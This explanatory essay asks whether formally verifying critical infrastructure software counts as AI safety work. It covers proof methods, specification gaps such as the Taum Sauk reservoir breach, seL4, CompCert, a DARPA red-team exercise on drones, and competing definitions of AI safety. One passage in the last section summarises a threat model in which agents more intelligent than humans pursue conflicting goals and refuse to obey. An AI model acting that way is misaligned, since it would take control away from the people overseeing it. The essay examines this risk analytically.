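# Does formal verification of critical infrastructure software count as AI safety work?

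## What is formal verification, and what does a proof about software establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a machine checking the proof, that a system meets a written specification in every case that a model of the system covers. A specification states precisely what the system must do or must never do. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing and to the work of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare some two decades later. The early proofs were done on paper and concerned small programs. The largest modern proofs run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and software checks them.

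Engineers use formal verification where failure would be most serious, as in railway signalling, flight control, operating systems and cryptography. Much of this is critical infrastructure software, meaning its failure can stop or endanger services such as power, water, transport, health care, finance or communications. Nearly all of it is also classical software, which follows rules that people wrote as code rather than rules learned from data. Even so, in May 2026 a British public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, invited proposals for verified security software under a programme called Safeguarded AI. Donaldson (2026), an Imperial College London computer scientist whose project the programme funds, reports that teams must build production-grade components and prove their key properties. Whether that is AI safety work depends partly on what such a proof establishes.

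### Testing and proof

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what someone expected. Galois' *formal methods*, an introduction by a company that does verification for clients, describes a small function in a nuclear reactor's monitoring software. The function returns true if the temperature is below 2,200 and false otherwise. A tester would try 2,200 and a few values on either side. An integer in C usually has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer could just about try them all, but a function with two such inputs has more than 10^19 combinations, which is too many to test.

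A proof can cover every possible temperature, however many there are. If the temperature is below 2,200, the comparison in the code yields true, as the specification requires, and if it is 2,200 or more, the comparison yields false. Every integer falls into one of these two cases, so nobody has to run the program to check them.

Donaldson repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) adds that deployed software often has defects in lines of code that a test did run, but not in the precise way that would have exposed the fault. Testing has its own advantages, though. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then moved to fuzzing, which is testing with randomly generated inputs, because it can handle programs of millions of lines and finds bugs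 that developers go on to fix. A test also runs the real program on a real machine, while a proof is about a model of the program and machine.

### A tank, a pump and a proof

A water tank controller illustrates the parts of a proof. The tank holds 100 units and starts at 50. The controller reads a level sensor at each step and may run the pump only when the reading is below 90. The specification is that the level always stays below 95.

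To prove this, one needs a model, a mathematical description of the tank, the pump and the controller. Write $x_t$ for the true level after $t$ steps and $s_t$ for the sensor's reading. The model has four rules:

- The level starts at 50, so $x_0 = 50$.
- If $s_t < 90$, the pump may run and adds at most 5, so $x_{t+1} \le x_t + 5$.
- If $s_t \ge 90$, the pump is off and the level does not rise, so $x_{t+1} \le x_t$.
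- The sensor is accurate, so $s_t = x_t$.

The proof uses induction, showing that the property holds at the start and that no single step can break it. At the start the level is 50, which is below 95. Suppose the level is below 95 at some step. If the reading is below 90, so is the true level, and adding at most 5 leaves it below 95. If the reading is 90 or more, the level does not rise, so it stays below 95. The property therefore holds after any number of steps.

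An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and finding one is often the hard part. "The level is never exactly 97" is also true of this tank, but induction on that statement alone fails, because a level of 98 satisfies it and the tank could then drain by one unit to 97. The real tank never reaches 98, but proving that requires the stronger statement about 95.

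The model is also deliberately crude. It does not limit how fast the tank drains, so the level can fall from 80 to 0 in one step, which no real tank would do. This does no harm, because anything proved about a model that includes every real behaviour and some impossible ones also holds for the real system. Such a model is called an over-approximation.

### The same proof with a bad sensor

If the sensor can read up to 10 units too low, the pump can run whenever the true level is below 100. Suppose the sensor reads 10 units too low throughout, and the pump adds 4 units in the first step and 5 in each of the next nine. The true level is now 99, but the sensor reads 89. The controller follows its rule exactly and runs the pump once more, which would raise the level to 104 in a tank that holds 100.

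The proof has no error. It established that the level stays below 95 if the four rules hold, and the fourth rule no longer holds. The owner wanted the tank, with its actual sensor, not to overflow. The difference between what someone proved and what people wanted to be true is the specification gap.

Lowering the pump's shutoff setting can repair this particular gap. If the controller stops the pump at a reading of $T$ and the sensor reads at most $e$ too low, the pump runs only at true levels below $T + e$, and the level stays below $T + e + 5$. The original setting of 90 tolerates an error of 5. For an error of 10, the setting must come down to 85. But the new proof assumes that the error never exceeds 10, which somebody has to check by examining the sensor.

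Nearly the same thing happened at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumps water up to a hilltop reservoir. In 2004 the operator lined the reservoir and installed new pressure sensors in plastic pipes. It did not anchor the pipes to the wall because the bolts would have pierced the liner. According to the FERC Independent Panel of Consultants' *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006), an inquiry for the US federal energy regulator, the pipes shifted and lifted the sensors, which then read too low. Staff noticed in the autumn of 2005 and lowered the automatic cut-offs by two feet. This repair, described in the last paragraph, works only while the error stays within the allowance.

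On 14 December 2005, an operator stopped the last pump by hand when the sensors showed the water at 1,593.7 feet, just below the automatic cut-off at 1,594. Water was already flowing over the lowest part of the wall, at 1,597 feet. The panel used a second gauge to estimate that the reading was about 4.2 feet too low, while its analysis of the previous night's sensor record suggested an error of at least two feet. The backup probes were too high to stop the pump in time. The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes through a breach some 720 feet wide. The main shutdown system had behaved consistently with its settings and the readings it received, so a flawless proof of its logic that assumed accurate sensors would not have prevented the breach.

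### Where else the gap opens

Problems can also arise in the specification, not only in the physical world as at Taum Sauk. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because its author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. They also took 182 small programs in which the English description and the formal specification deliberately disagreed. The verifier accepted all of them because it never processes the English.

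*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) collects similar errors in specifications that language models wrote. One specification should have required two numbers to share no common factor, but it required only that they not both be even, so it accepts 3 and 6. Another was so convoluted that it rejected correct answers. A specification that is too weak is much worse than one that is too strong, because the proof succeeds and nothing alerts anyone to the error. If the specification is too strong, the proof of a good program fails and somebody investigates.

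A specification can also be correct but leave out the property that matters. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on security software that AI coding agents wrote and verified, including an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. SSH derives its keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the code swapped two of them. Every proof still passed, because the proofs ruled out run-time errors such as overflows and nobody had written the order of the values into the specification. An ordinary test against a standard server written by someone else caught the mistake. The opening exchange appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed.

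*Intent Formalization* (2026) describes an "intent gap" between what a user means and what a program does, and notes that software engineering has always had one. A proof shows that the program meets its formal specification. People still have to review whether the specification captures what the user meant, and the hope is that a specification is shorter and easier to judge than the code.

The model of the machine can be wrong too. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, which Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in a well-known textbook. The program finds the middle of a range by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. This is correct for mathematical integers, but a 32-bit integer cannot exceed $2^{31} - 1$, and a sum above that limit wraps round to a negative number. The bug appears only with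 lists of about a billion items or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s, so it went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years.

*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) makes the point with an even smaller program, the same few lines for computing a factorial written in two programming languages. Given 30, one version returns the correct 33-digit number, while the other returns a wrong 18-digit number because its integers have a fixed size. So we can't say whether those lines are correct without specifying which arithmetic they run on.

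### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes: the program that checks it, the model of the hardware, the specification, and any unverified code. For the tank, it includes the accuracy of the sensor, the limit of 5 units per step, the absence of other inflows such as rain, and the computer and compiler that turn the controller's rule into electrical signals.

Some projects publish the assumptions behind their proofs. *What the Proofs Assume*, from the developers of the verified operating system kernel seL4, lists several. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on one family of processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that attached devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers regard such a list as a strength, and I think they are right, because it gives a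 reviewer a few specific items to examine instead of many thousands of lines of code. They also concede that some assumption about the physical world always remains, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a verified system as easily as in any other.

The checker is also part of the trusted base, and checkers have bugs. Donaldson and colleagues tested commercial tools that chip designers use to confirm that two descriptions of a circuit are equivalent, and got several of them to "prove" false statements. Donaldson has doubts about how dangerous such bugs are in practice. The cases above lend his doubts some support, since none of them resulted from a bug in the checker.

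### The main families of method

Verification tools differ mainly in how much of the argument they find automatically, but also in whether they are sound. A sound method never classifies a system as safe when it is unsafe within the model.

Model checking is the most automated method. The user describes a system and a property in formal languages, and the tool explores every state the system can reach. It either confirms the property or returns a sequence of steps that violates it, which helps greatly with debugging. One tank with levels in whole units has 101 states, which a model checker could explore almost instantly, but ten independent tanks have about 10^20 combinations. Researchers have many ways to reduce this "state explosion" problem, but none works for every system. For instance, a tool can skip duplicate arrangements if parts of the system are interchangeable, but Donaldson points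 out that the saving is enormous for a fully connected network and slight for a ring. The user's main job is to keep the model small enough to explore. Some tools check every case only up to a fixed size, which finds many mistakes but leaves larger cases unchecked.

Abstract interpretation avoids the explosion by working with sets of values instead of single ones. For the tank, such a tool could start with the range from 50 to 50 and widen it step by step until it stopped growing, just short of 95, finding the invariant without help. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a program multiplies a number between −3 and 3 by itself. A simple range analysis calculates that the product of two numbers in that range lies between −9 and 9, and warns that the square might be negative. The warning is wrong, but the tool is still sound because its range includes every result the program can produce. The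 user writes little or nothing and spends the time sorting real alarms from false ones. Not every analyser is sound, however. The National Academies observe that static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, often miss real faults as well.

Annotated code requires more thought from the programmer, who writes down what each function requires and guarantees, along with an invariant for each loop. The tool turns these annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be true. Philipp's project produced 49,280 such formulas from about 78,000 lines of code. The tool he used, for a language called SPARK, offers guarantees of three strengths: that data is initialised and flows as declared, that the program is free of run-time errors, and that it computes what is specified.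 "Verified" can refer to any of the three, so a buyer learns little from the word alone. The method has a persistent problem with instability. Renaming a variable can make a working proof time out, and Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon Web Services who reported that this had delayed deployments.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle can handle the most intricate arguments, but they have traditionally required the most labour. The user constructs the proof, with some automation for routine steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference. Ringer and colleagues restrict their survey to tools of this design, because users then don't have to trust the large, complicated software that helped find the proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, has more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler code, and changing the code can require extensive changes to the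 proof. Language models can now write such proofs, which reduces this labour.

Few projects use the most demanding method throughout. Galois gives the example of an airline that might verify a plane's flight controls but use a cheaper method for the entertainment system.

### Safety, security and learned behaviour

Engineers use "safety" for the absence of unacceptable harm and "security" for resistance to an adversary. The National Academies describe a flaw that shows the difference. A service on early internet machines failed to limit the length of its input, which in normal use rarely caused anything worse than a mysterious crash. In 1988 the Internet Worm exploited the flaw, and much of the network went down. For the tank, a setting of 85 protects against a sensor that drifts by up to 10 units, but not against an intruder who makes the sensor always report 50.

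Proof is attractive for both purposes because it covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. But attackers also look for weaknesses that the model leaves out. If the model omits time, for example, an encryption program can be provably correct and still leak its key through tiny differences in how long it takes to run.

In all these examples, a person wrote the rules. A neural network has no equivalent of the line in the tank's controller that compares the reading with 90. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the training examples, and its behaviour arises from all the weights together. Often there is no specification either, since nobody can define precisely which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

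A language model computes its next word, or part of a word, as a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Donaldson's team aims to prove that the software that runs the model, which is heavily optimised for speed, computes exactly that function. Such a proof would hold for any weights, even random numbers.

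## What has formal verification achieved in critical infrastructure, and at what cost?

Until about 2025, people wrote nearly all formal proofs about software themselves, and few large systems had one. The best-known cases come from railways, aircraft, operating systems and cloud computing, and they differ widely in what the proof covered and what it cost.

### A driverless metro line

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 and has no drivers, so its passengers depend on the train control software. The developers used the B method, which starts from an abstract description of a system and the properties it must preserve. Engineers add detail in steps until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. Each step generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be true if the step is free of errors. The tool proves most of them automatically, and people prove the rest.

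This division of labour can make proof take surprisingly little work. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system safety mailing list, gives numbers for other projects that used the method. One had 158,000 lines of generated code and 43,610 proof obligations. People had to prove only 3.3% of these, or about 1,440, which took 4.6 person-months. On New York's Canarsie Line, the on-board safety software alone was larger than all of line 14's safety software, which had about 86,000 lines. Proof took 9 of the 55 person-months that the post lists for Canarsie, while putting the requirements into formal language took 28. Functional testing took another 9, so proof did not replace it.

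CLEARSY, which sells the B method's main tool, says in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that line 14 still relies on this software after more than 25 years. It quotes a manager at the metro's operator, who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY has an obvious interest in reporting a success, and there is no identical line running conventional software for comparison, but 25 years of daily service is still a long test.

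### An operating system kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel always behaves as specified.

The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of each request that a program can make, the executable specification adds all the data structures and algorithms, and the third description is the C code. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, the team proved that the executable specification allows only behaviour that the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the executable specification allows. The C code therefore never departs from the abstract specification, so the kernel never crashes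 or enters an infinite loop, provided that the compiler, the hardware and the unverified code behave as assumed. The model places no restriction on what user programs do, so the result holds even if they are malicious.

Most of the labour went into invariants like the one about the water tank. They took 80% of the effort in the proof linking the two specifications. The team proved more than 150 of them. For example, if the kernel holds a permission to reply to a program thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Every kernel operation has to preserve every invariant, so even operations that have nothing to do with replies must preserve this one.

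The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. For example, one chip signals "no interrupt" with the hexadecimal value FF, but the kernel checked for zero. Many of these defects could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof over testing, because the first 16 were found through incidental use and nobody had yet run a serious testing campaign.

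Published figures for seL4 differ mainly because they count different things. In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the British funder's call for verified security software, gives the total of 9,300 lines. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel, gives the verified part as 7,500 lines of C, which excludes the assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code.

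Klein and colleagues report that the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and coding the kernel took another 2.2. Trustworthy Systems gives a total of about 25 person-years, including documentation, while ARIA gives approximately 27 without a breakdown. The proof grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 by 2015. By then the team had extended it to cover further security properties and had shown that the compiled program preserves the meaning of the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted.

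Klein and colleagues estimated that a team using their methods could build and verify another kernel like seL4 in 8 person-years. A standard cost model predicts 4 person-years for an ordinary kernel of that size with no assurance, so on this estimate proof would double the effort. They also compared their costs with those of a demanding form of conventional security certification, using a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4. The group's own web page gives the rule as $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million, and this tenfold difference makes the rule little help in judging whether proof costs less than certification.

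### A compiler, and the aircraft that need one

A proof about source code says little about a running program if the compiler mistranslates it. CompCert, which Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described in 2009, translates a large subset of C into machine-level instructions and comes with a proof that it preserves the program's meaning. The central theorem covers every source program $S$, compiled program $C$ and behaviour $B$:

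$$\mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C)\ \text{ and }\ S \Downarrow B\ \text{ and }\ B \notin \mathrm{Wrong} \;\Longrightarrow\; C \Downarrow B$$

In words, if the compiler succeeds in turning $S$ into $C$, and $S$ runs with behaviour $B$, then $C$ runs with the same behaviour, unless $B$ is an error such as reading past the end of an array. "Behaviour" includes all the program's input and output and whether it ever stops. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. Testing is needed to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

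CompCert took much less work than seL4. In 2009 it consisted of 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) and had taken three person-years. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) suggests two reasons. It is easy to define what a correct compiler does, but nobody can briefly define what a correct kernel does. Compilers also work in separate passes, each of which can have its own proof, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another.

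Donaldson breaks the 42,000 lines down into 32,000 lines of proof, about 6,000 of compiler and 4,000 defining the languages involved. The project then grew. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years, and lecture slides from the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* give about 100,000 lines and six person-years as of 2018. ARIA uses the 2018 figures but describes all 100,000 lines as proofs, although they also include the compiler.

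Such a compiler is particularly useful to aircraft makers. Aviation authorities judge airborne software by a standard called DO-178C, and a supplement, DO-333, sets out how formal analysis can serve as evidence. A manufacturer that proves something about its source code must still show that the compiled program behaves the same way. Leroy reports that companies using an ordinary compiler would switch off its optimisations, which made the software slower, and review the resulting instructions by hand, which took time. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 12% improvement in the worst-case running time of some Airbus software thanks to CompCert.

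In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that its compiler had qualified for use on a computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time the use of a compiler had earned credit towards certification under DO-178C and DO-333. The project called the qualification "a huge effort", and it came 18 years after the compiler's first public release. Evidently the machine-checked proof did not replace the rest of the certification process. But Fisher and colleagues argue that manufacturers could redirect some of the effort they already put into certification to proof, perhaps at a lower total cost.

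### A helicopter under attack

In 2012 the US defence research agency DARPA began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether verified software could keep attackers out of vehicles. Teams worked on a small quadcopter, ground vehicles and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. A red team of professional attackers had six weeks at a time to break in, with full access to the source code and documents. In its first assessment, the team took control of the quadcopter in flight.

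Fisher and colleagues report that by the end of the first phase, the red team could no longer break into the quadcopter. It now had about 80,000 lines of new high-assurance code. The developers had proved that the code was free of memory errors, which attackers often exploit, and that it discarded any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials.

In a harder test during the second phase, seL4 divided one computer on each aircraft into two compartments, one for the security-critical code and one for an ordinary Linux system with unverified camera software. The red team received administrator's rights in the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. It could destroy the camera software, but it could not leave the compartment or disrupt either aircraft, even when it attacked the quadcopter from on board in mid-flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference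 in handling with the new software. The test suggests that a fairly small verified component can protect a vehicle full of unverified code, which matters a great deal for infrastructure that is too expensive to rebuild.

*The Fracture Project* (2017), by Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, credits the final systems with unprecedented security against many important classes of attack, but also lists the problems that remained. One aircraft violated its geofence, the boundary that its software was supposed to enforce. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the developers had modelled its braking ability poorly. Draper attributes both problems to specifications that did not match what people wanted, so they are the same kind of failure as the tank with the bad sensor. The programme also excluded much of communications security, and vulnerabilities remained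 there. Some non-expert users believed that the tools guaranteed more than they did.

Fisher and colleagues report that in the final demonstration neither malware from a disloyal mechanic nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone. Draper does not identify the aircraft that violated its geofence, so the two accounts may concern different vehicles or different attacks. Either way, the common summary that the red team could not break in is true only for certain tests and for the kinds of attack the programme chose to cover.

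### Bugs in verified systems

Random testing of compilers has produced some of the best evidence on what proof adds. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, then compared the outputs of each program when compiled by different compilers. If the outputs differ, at least one of the compilers is probably wrong. According to Fisher and colleagues, the project reported 325 compiler bugs, including some in CompCert.

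The CompCert bugs were in its front end, which reads the programmer's text, and its model of the hardware, neither of which had a proof. Leroy's 2009 paper had listed the front end as unverified, along with the assembler and the linker, which produce the final executable file. Every other compiler in the study also had bugs in its middle stages, where it transforms and optimises the program. About six processor-years of testing found none in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof covered. Running the same test on compilers with and without a proof is close to a controlled experiment, and the result matched what CompCert's developers had claimed for the proof. They added a verified parser and type checker in 2014 and 2015.

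A study of distributed systems, in which many computers have to stay consistent even when messages go missing and machines fail, had a similar result. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some caused servers to crash or return wrong answers to clients. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, such as the routines that send messages over the network or write to disk. A few were in the specifications and the verification tools. Fonseca's team found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, which people usually find the hardest part to get right.

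Engineers can use these studies to decide where to test. If a fault in a verified system is likely to be in the specification or at the edge of what the proof covers, then random testing and outside attackers should concentrate there. But each study covered only a few systems, so they don't show that verified code never fails.

### What happens when the program changes?

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published an influential attack on program verification. One of their arguments was that real programs keep changing. In a passage that Donaldson quotes, they wrote that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification". A determined researcher might spend two or three years verifying a significant program, but its users would soon want it modified, and the three saw no reason to expect the new version to be easier to verify.

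The seL4 team had to deal with this problem while the kernel was still developing. Klein and colleagues found that the cost of updating the proof depended on the kind of change:

- Local optimisations that did not affect the kernel's visible behaviour were cheap, with effort roughly in proportion to the size of the change.
- A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and code, and less than a week to verify.
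- Interrupts and a fuller treatment of memory added 37% to the prototype's code and changed 12% of what was there. Re-verification took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the effort spent on verification up to then.
- A new kind of permission, which let a program reply to a message once, changed less than 5% of the code. It took about one person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort.

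Even the worst of these changes took only about a third as much work as the earlier verification, so DeMillo and his co-authors were wrong to expect that a modified program would be as hard to verify as a new one. But they were right that a small change can require a lot of work. The one-time reply permission involved only a few lines, but it took disproportionate effort to verify because it broke assumptions that proofs all over the kernel relied on.

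The team also replied that much ordinary maintenance consists of fixing implementation bugs, which a verified kernel should not need, at least in the part that the proof covers. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* that they had kept the proof up to date through almost a decade of changes, and that no other proof of this scale had such a history. That is impressive, but it also suggests that few others had managed to maintain such a proof or even tried.

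Amazon Web Services wanted to use proof to make its authorization engine safer to change. The engine decides whether each request to use a customer's data or computers may go ahead, so a careless change could lock out legitimate users or let in intruders. By the company's account, its engineers spent four years writing a replacement in Dafny, a language for annotated code, and put it into service in 2024. They proved that the new engine met a specification of the old one's behaviour. Nobody had previously written that specification, so they also compared the two engines on about 10^15 real requests.

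This engine's unstable proofs delayed deployments, and Donaldson reports that the problem grew with the code. The 1979 argument concerned changes that require a new argument, but with automated solvers, engineers may have to repair a proof even when the old argument still holds. Amazon has published advice on writing Dafny code to reduce this risk and has acknowledged that instability hindered the language's adoption.

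### Why so few projects used it

Formal verification worked in these cases but remained rare, partly because few people could do it. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) thinks perhaps a few hundred people could write proofs like those for seL4, though he calls this a wild guess. He calculates that verifying seL4 took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code.

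His main explanation is economic. For most systems, the expected cost of bugs to the developer is lower than the cost of proving that there are none, partly because users bear much of the damage. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022, and argue that such sums justify more verification. But proof would not have prevented all of those failures, and a national total gives no single company a reason to pay for verification, especially if its customers bear most of the losses from its bugs. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the calculation could change if the law made software companies in some industries liable for damage from their bugs. They also note that security flaws are hard to price, because an intelligent attacker will steer a system towards its weakest point, whereas ordinary faults are more or less random.

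Verified systems also tended to arrive late and lack features, and most ran somewhat slower than their rivals because every optimisation needed its own proof. Fisher and colleagues compare eight verified systems and regard only seL4 and CompCert as more than research prototypes. Less laborious methods with weaker guarantees became much more widely used. Facebook, for example, runs an analyser called Infer on each change its programmers submit. Infer takes less than ten minutes and covers only a few kinds of error, such as using a pointer that points to nothing.

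Donaldson adds reasons from inside the field. Researchers often demonstrated their methods on simplified languages, while real software mixes several languages with old libraries and complex build systems. Tools that can handle all this take years to write, and universities give little credit for them. Large proofs are also hard to divide among a team and fit badly with the common practice of releasing software in small, frequent steps.

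The hardest obstacle for critical infrastructure is probably that most of its software already exists. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because experts must first work out what it was meant to do, and it wasn't designed to be verified. All the systems above used new code written to be verified, including Amazon's, which replaced a working engine. Operators can follow the HACMS example and build a verified barrier around old software, but even this approach has spread slowly. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and industry have adopted tools from the programme. Yet according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, the Air Force was still preparing to try such methods on its Reaper drones 13 years after HACMS began.

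## What does "AI safety" include, and by what tests could this work belong to it?

The verified software in the last section contained no AI, and most of it predates serious worry about AI-driven attacks. Whether similar work today can belong to AI safety depends on what the term covers, and people in the field disagree about that. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that this disagreement has practical effects, because a field's boundary influences what its researchers read, who works with whom, which projects get funding and which experts politicians consult.

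### Preventing catastrophe

On the narrowest definition, AI safety means preventing catastrophe from future AI systems that are far more capable than today's. The main argument for worrying about this, which Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, set out in 2020, is that people might build autonomous agents much more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with their own. If those agents refused to obey, humanity could lose control of its future. Anyone who finds this plausible has good reason to give the problem its own field, because the loss would be permanent and affect everyone, unlike an ordinary product failure.

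Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect other statements of this view. A 2024 study of the AI safety community found that its members generally wanted to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" caused by machine learning. That year, David Dalrymple and colleagues, who want AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees, described the AI safety problem as a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its future. So some prominent advocates of proof in AI use the narrow definition.

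This definition has a narrow and a broad version. The narrow one covers only misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human intentions. The broad one also covers catastrophic misuse, such as a criminal using a language model to black out a country. Verified control software for a power grid could qualify under the broad version, but its developers would have to argue that it makes a catastrophe less likely, which is harder than showing that it prevents outages.

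Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the narrow definition excludes too much. Most technical work that people already call AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and the techniques are much the same whether the harm is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Under the narrow definition, whether work counts can also depend on how it is written up. If two papers reported similar experiments on a current model, but only one added that the results will hold for more dangerous models in future, only that one would count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

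### Preventing harm of any size

Their own definition covers any research project "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Those harms include bias, invasions of privacy, misinformation, AI-assisted terrorism and rogue AI. The definition excludes AI research with some other aim, such as work on how AI could enable new forms of political representation.

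They judge a definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm. They have a good case on the first test. Philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power shares almost no methods with work on software that detects unusual inputs to a classifier, and little besides a shared aim connects them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is less convincing, because the comparison nearly guarantees its result. They imagine one research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each should prevent, and others that rank the same way but may consider only catastrophes, or only engineering. The community with no restriction does best. Real funders can't compare every project with every other, and a narrow focus might help them even if they miss some good projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini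 answer one common worry, that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risks. Work on those risks would lose its automatic priority, but it would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives.

They also reject any broader definition, because the projects it added would not be aimed at reducing harm from AI, and nothing would unify the field. By their definition, formal verification does not count as AI safety work just because it makes society safer.

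Because of the words "aimed at", whether a project counts then depends largely on its builders' purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include harms that people cause with the help of AI, so a firewall built to stop AI-driven attacks seems to qualify. The same firewall, with the same code and proof, would not qualify if its builders had only human criminals in mind. That result is strange for anyone who cares about the water supply, but less strange as a way of describing a research field, since a field is defined partly by people's purposes.

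Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similarly broad view by reviewing published papers. They fear that people will equate AI safety with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This could put off researchers who approach safety from other directions and lead people who don't believe in such risks to resist safety measures in general.

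"AI Safety for Everyone" reviews 383 papers selected from nearly 2,800 results. Those results came from a November 2023 search of two databases for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and from following up references from 11 influential papers. The review sorts the papers into eight groups. The largest deals with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest includes the papers on existential risk.

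The search probably produced part of this result, because "robust" is a common word in machine learning for methods that tolerate messy data, whether or not safety is at stake. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Still, the review shows that many researchers publish work on the ordinary failures of current systems and regard it as safety research.

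For formal verification, their exclusion rules are more informative than their totals. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not include a need for safe AI in their stated motive, or were useful only in one narrow application. All three rules would exclude a proof about a metro controller, and the search would never have found it. Their definition covers a broad range of harms but still requires the work to be about AI.

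### Where maps of the field put cyberdefence

Lists of open problems in AI safety have usually included security. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety research on machine learning (ML) into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". Systemic safety concerns the surroundings in which people use AI, and it includes cybersecurity for two main reasons. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who breaks into that software may gain control of the AI. ML could also make attacks on power grids and other infrastructure cheaper and more frequent.

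However, Hendrycks and colleagues defined the whole field as machine learning research, so the cyberdefence they proposed uses machine learning, for instance to detect intruders or repair insecure code. By this standard, a firewall that engineers verified by hand is outside the field, but research on getting a language model to write the same proof could be inside it. The distinction made sense in a list of problems for machine learning researchers. It would be a poor general test now, because programmers use language models for all kinds of software, and a metro controller doesn't become AI safety work when a model helps to write it.

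*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also has a category of systemic safety, where it mentions formal methods as a way to help ensure that AI systems run in secure environments and consist of trustworthy software. This clearly covers a verified server for language models, but it covers a water utility's firewall only if the utility runs AI systems behind that firewall.

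The closest thing to an official account of the field is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It covers only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and only risks that arise at the frontier of its capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The official scope therefore narrowed just after both pairs of academics had argued for a wider one, although the stated reason was to complement other bodies that examine those harms.

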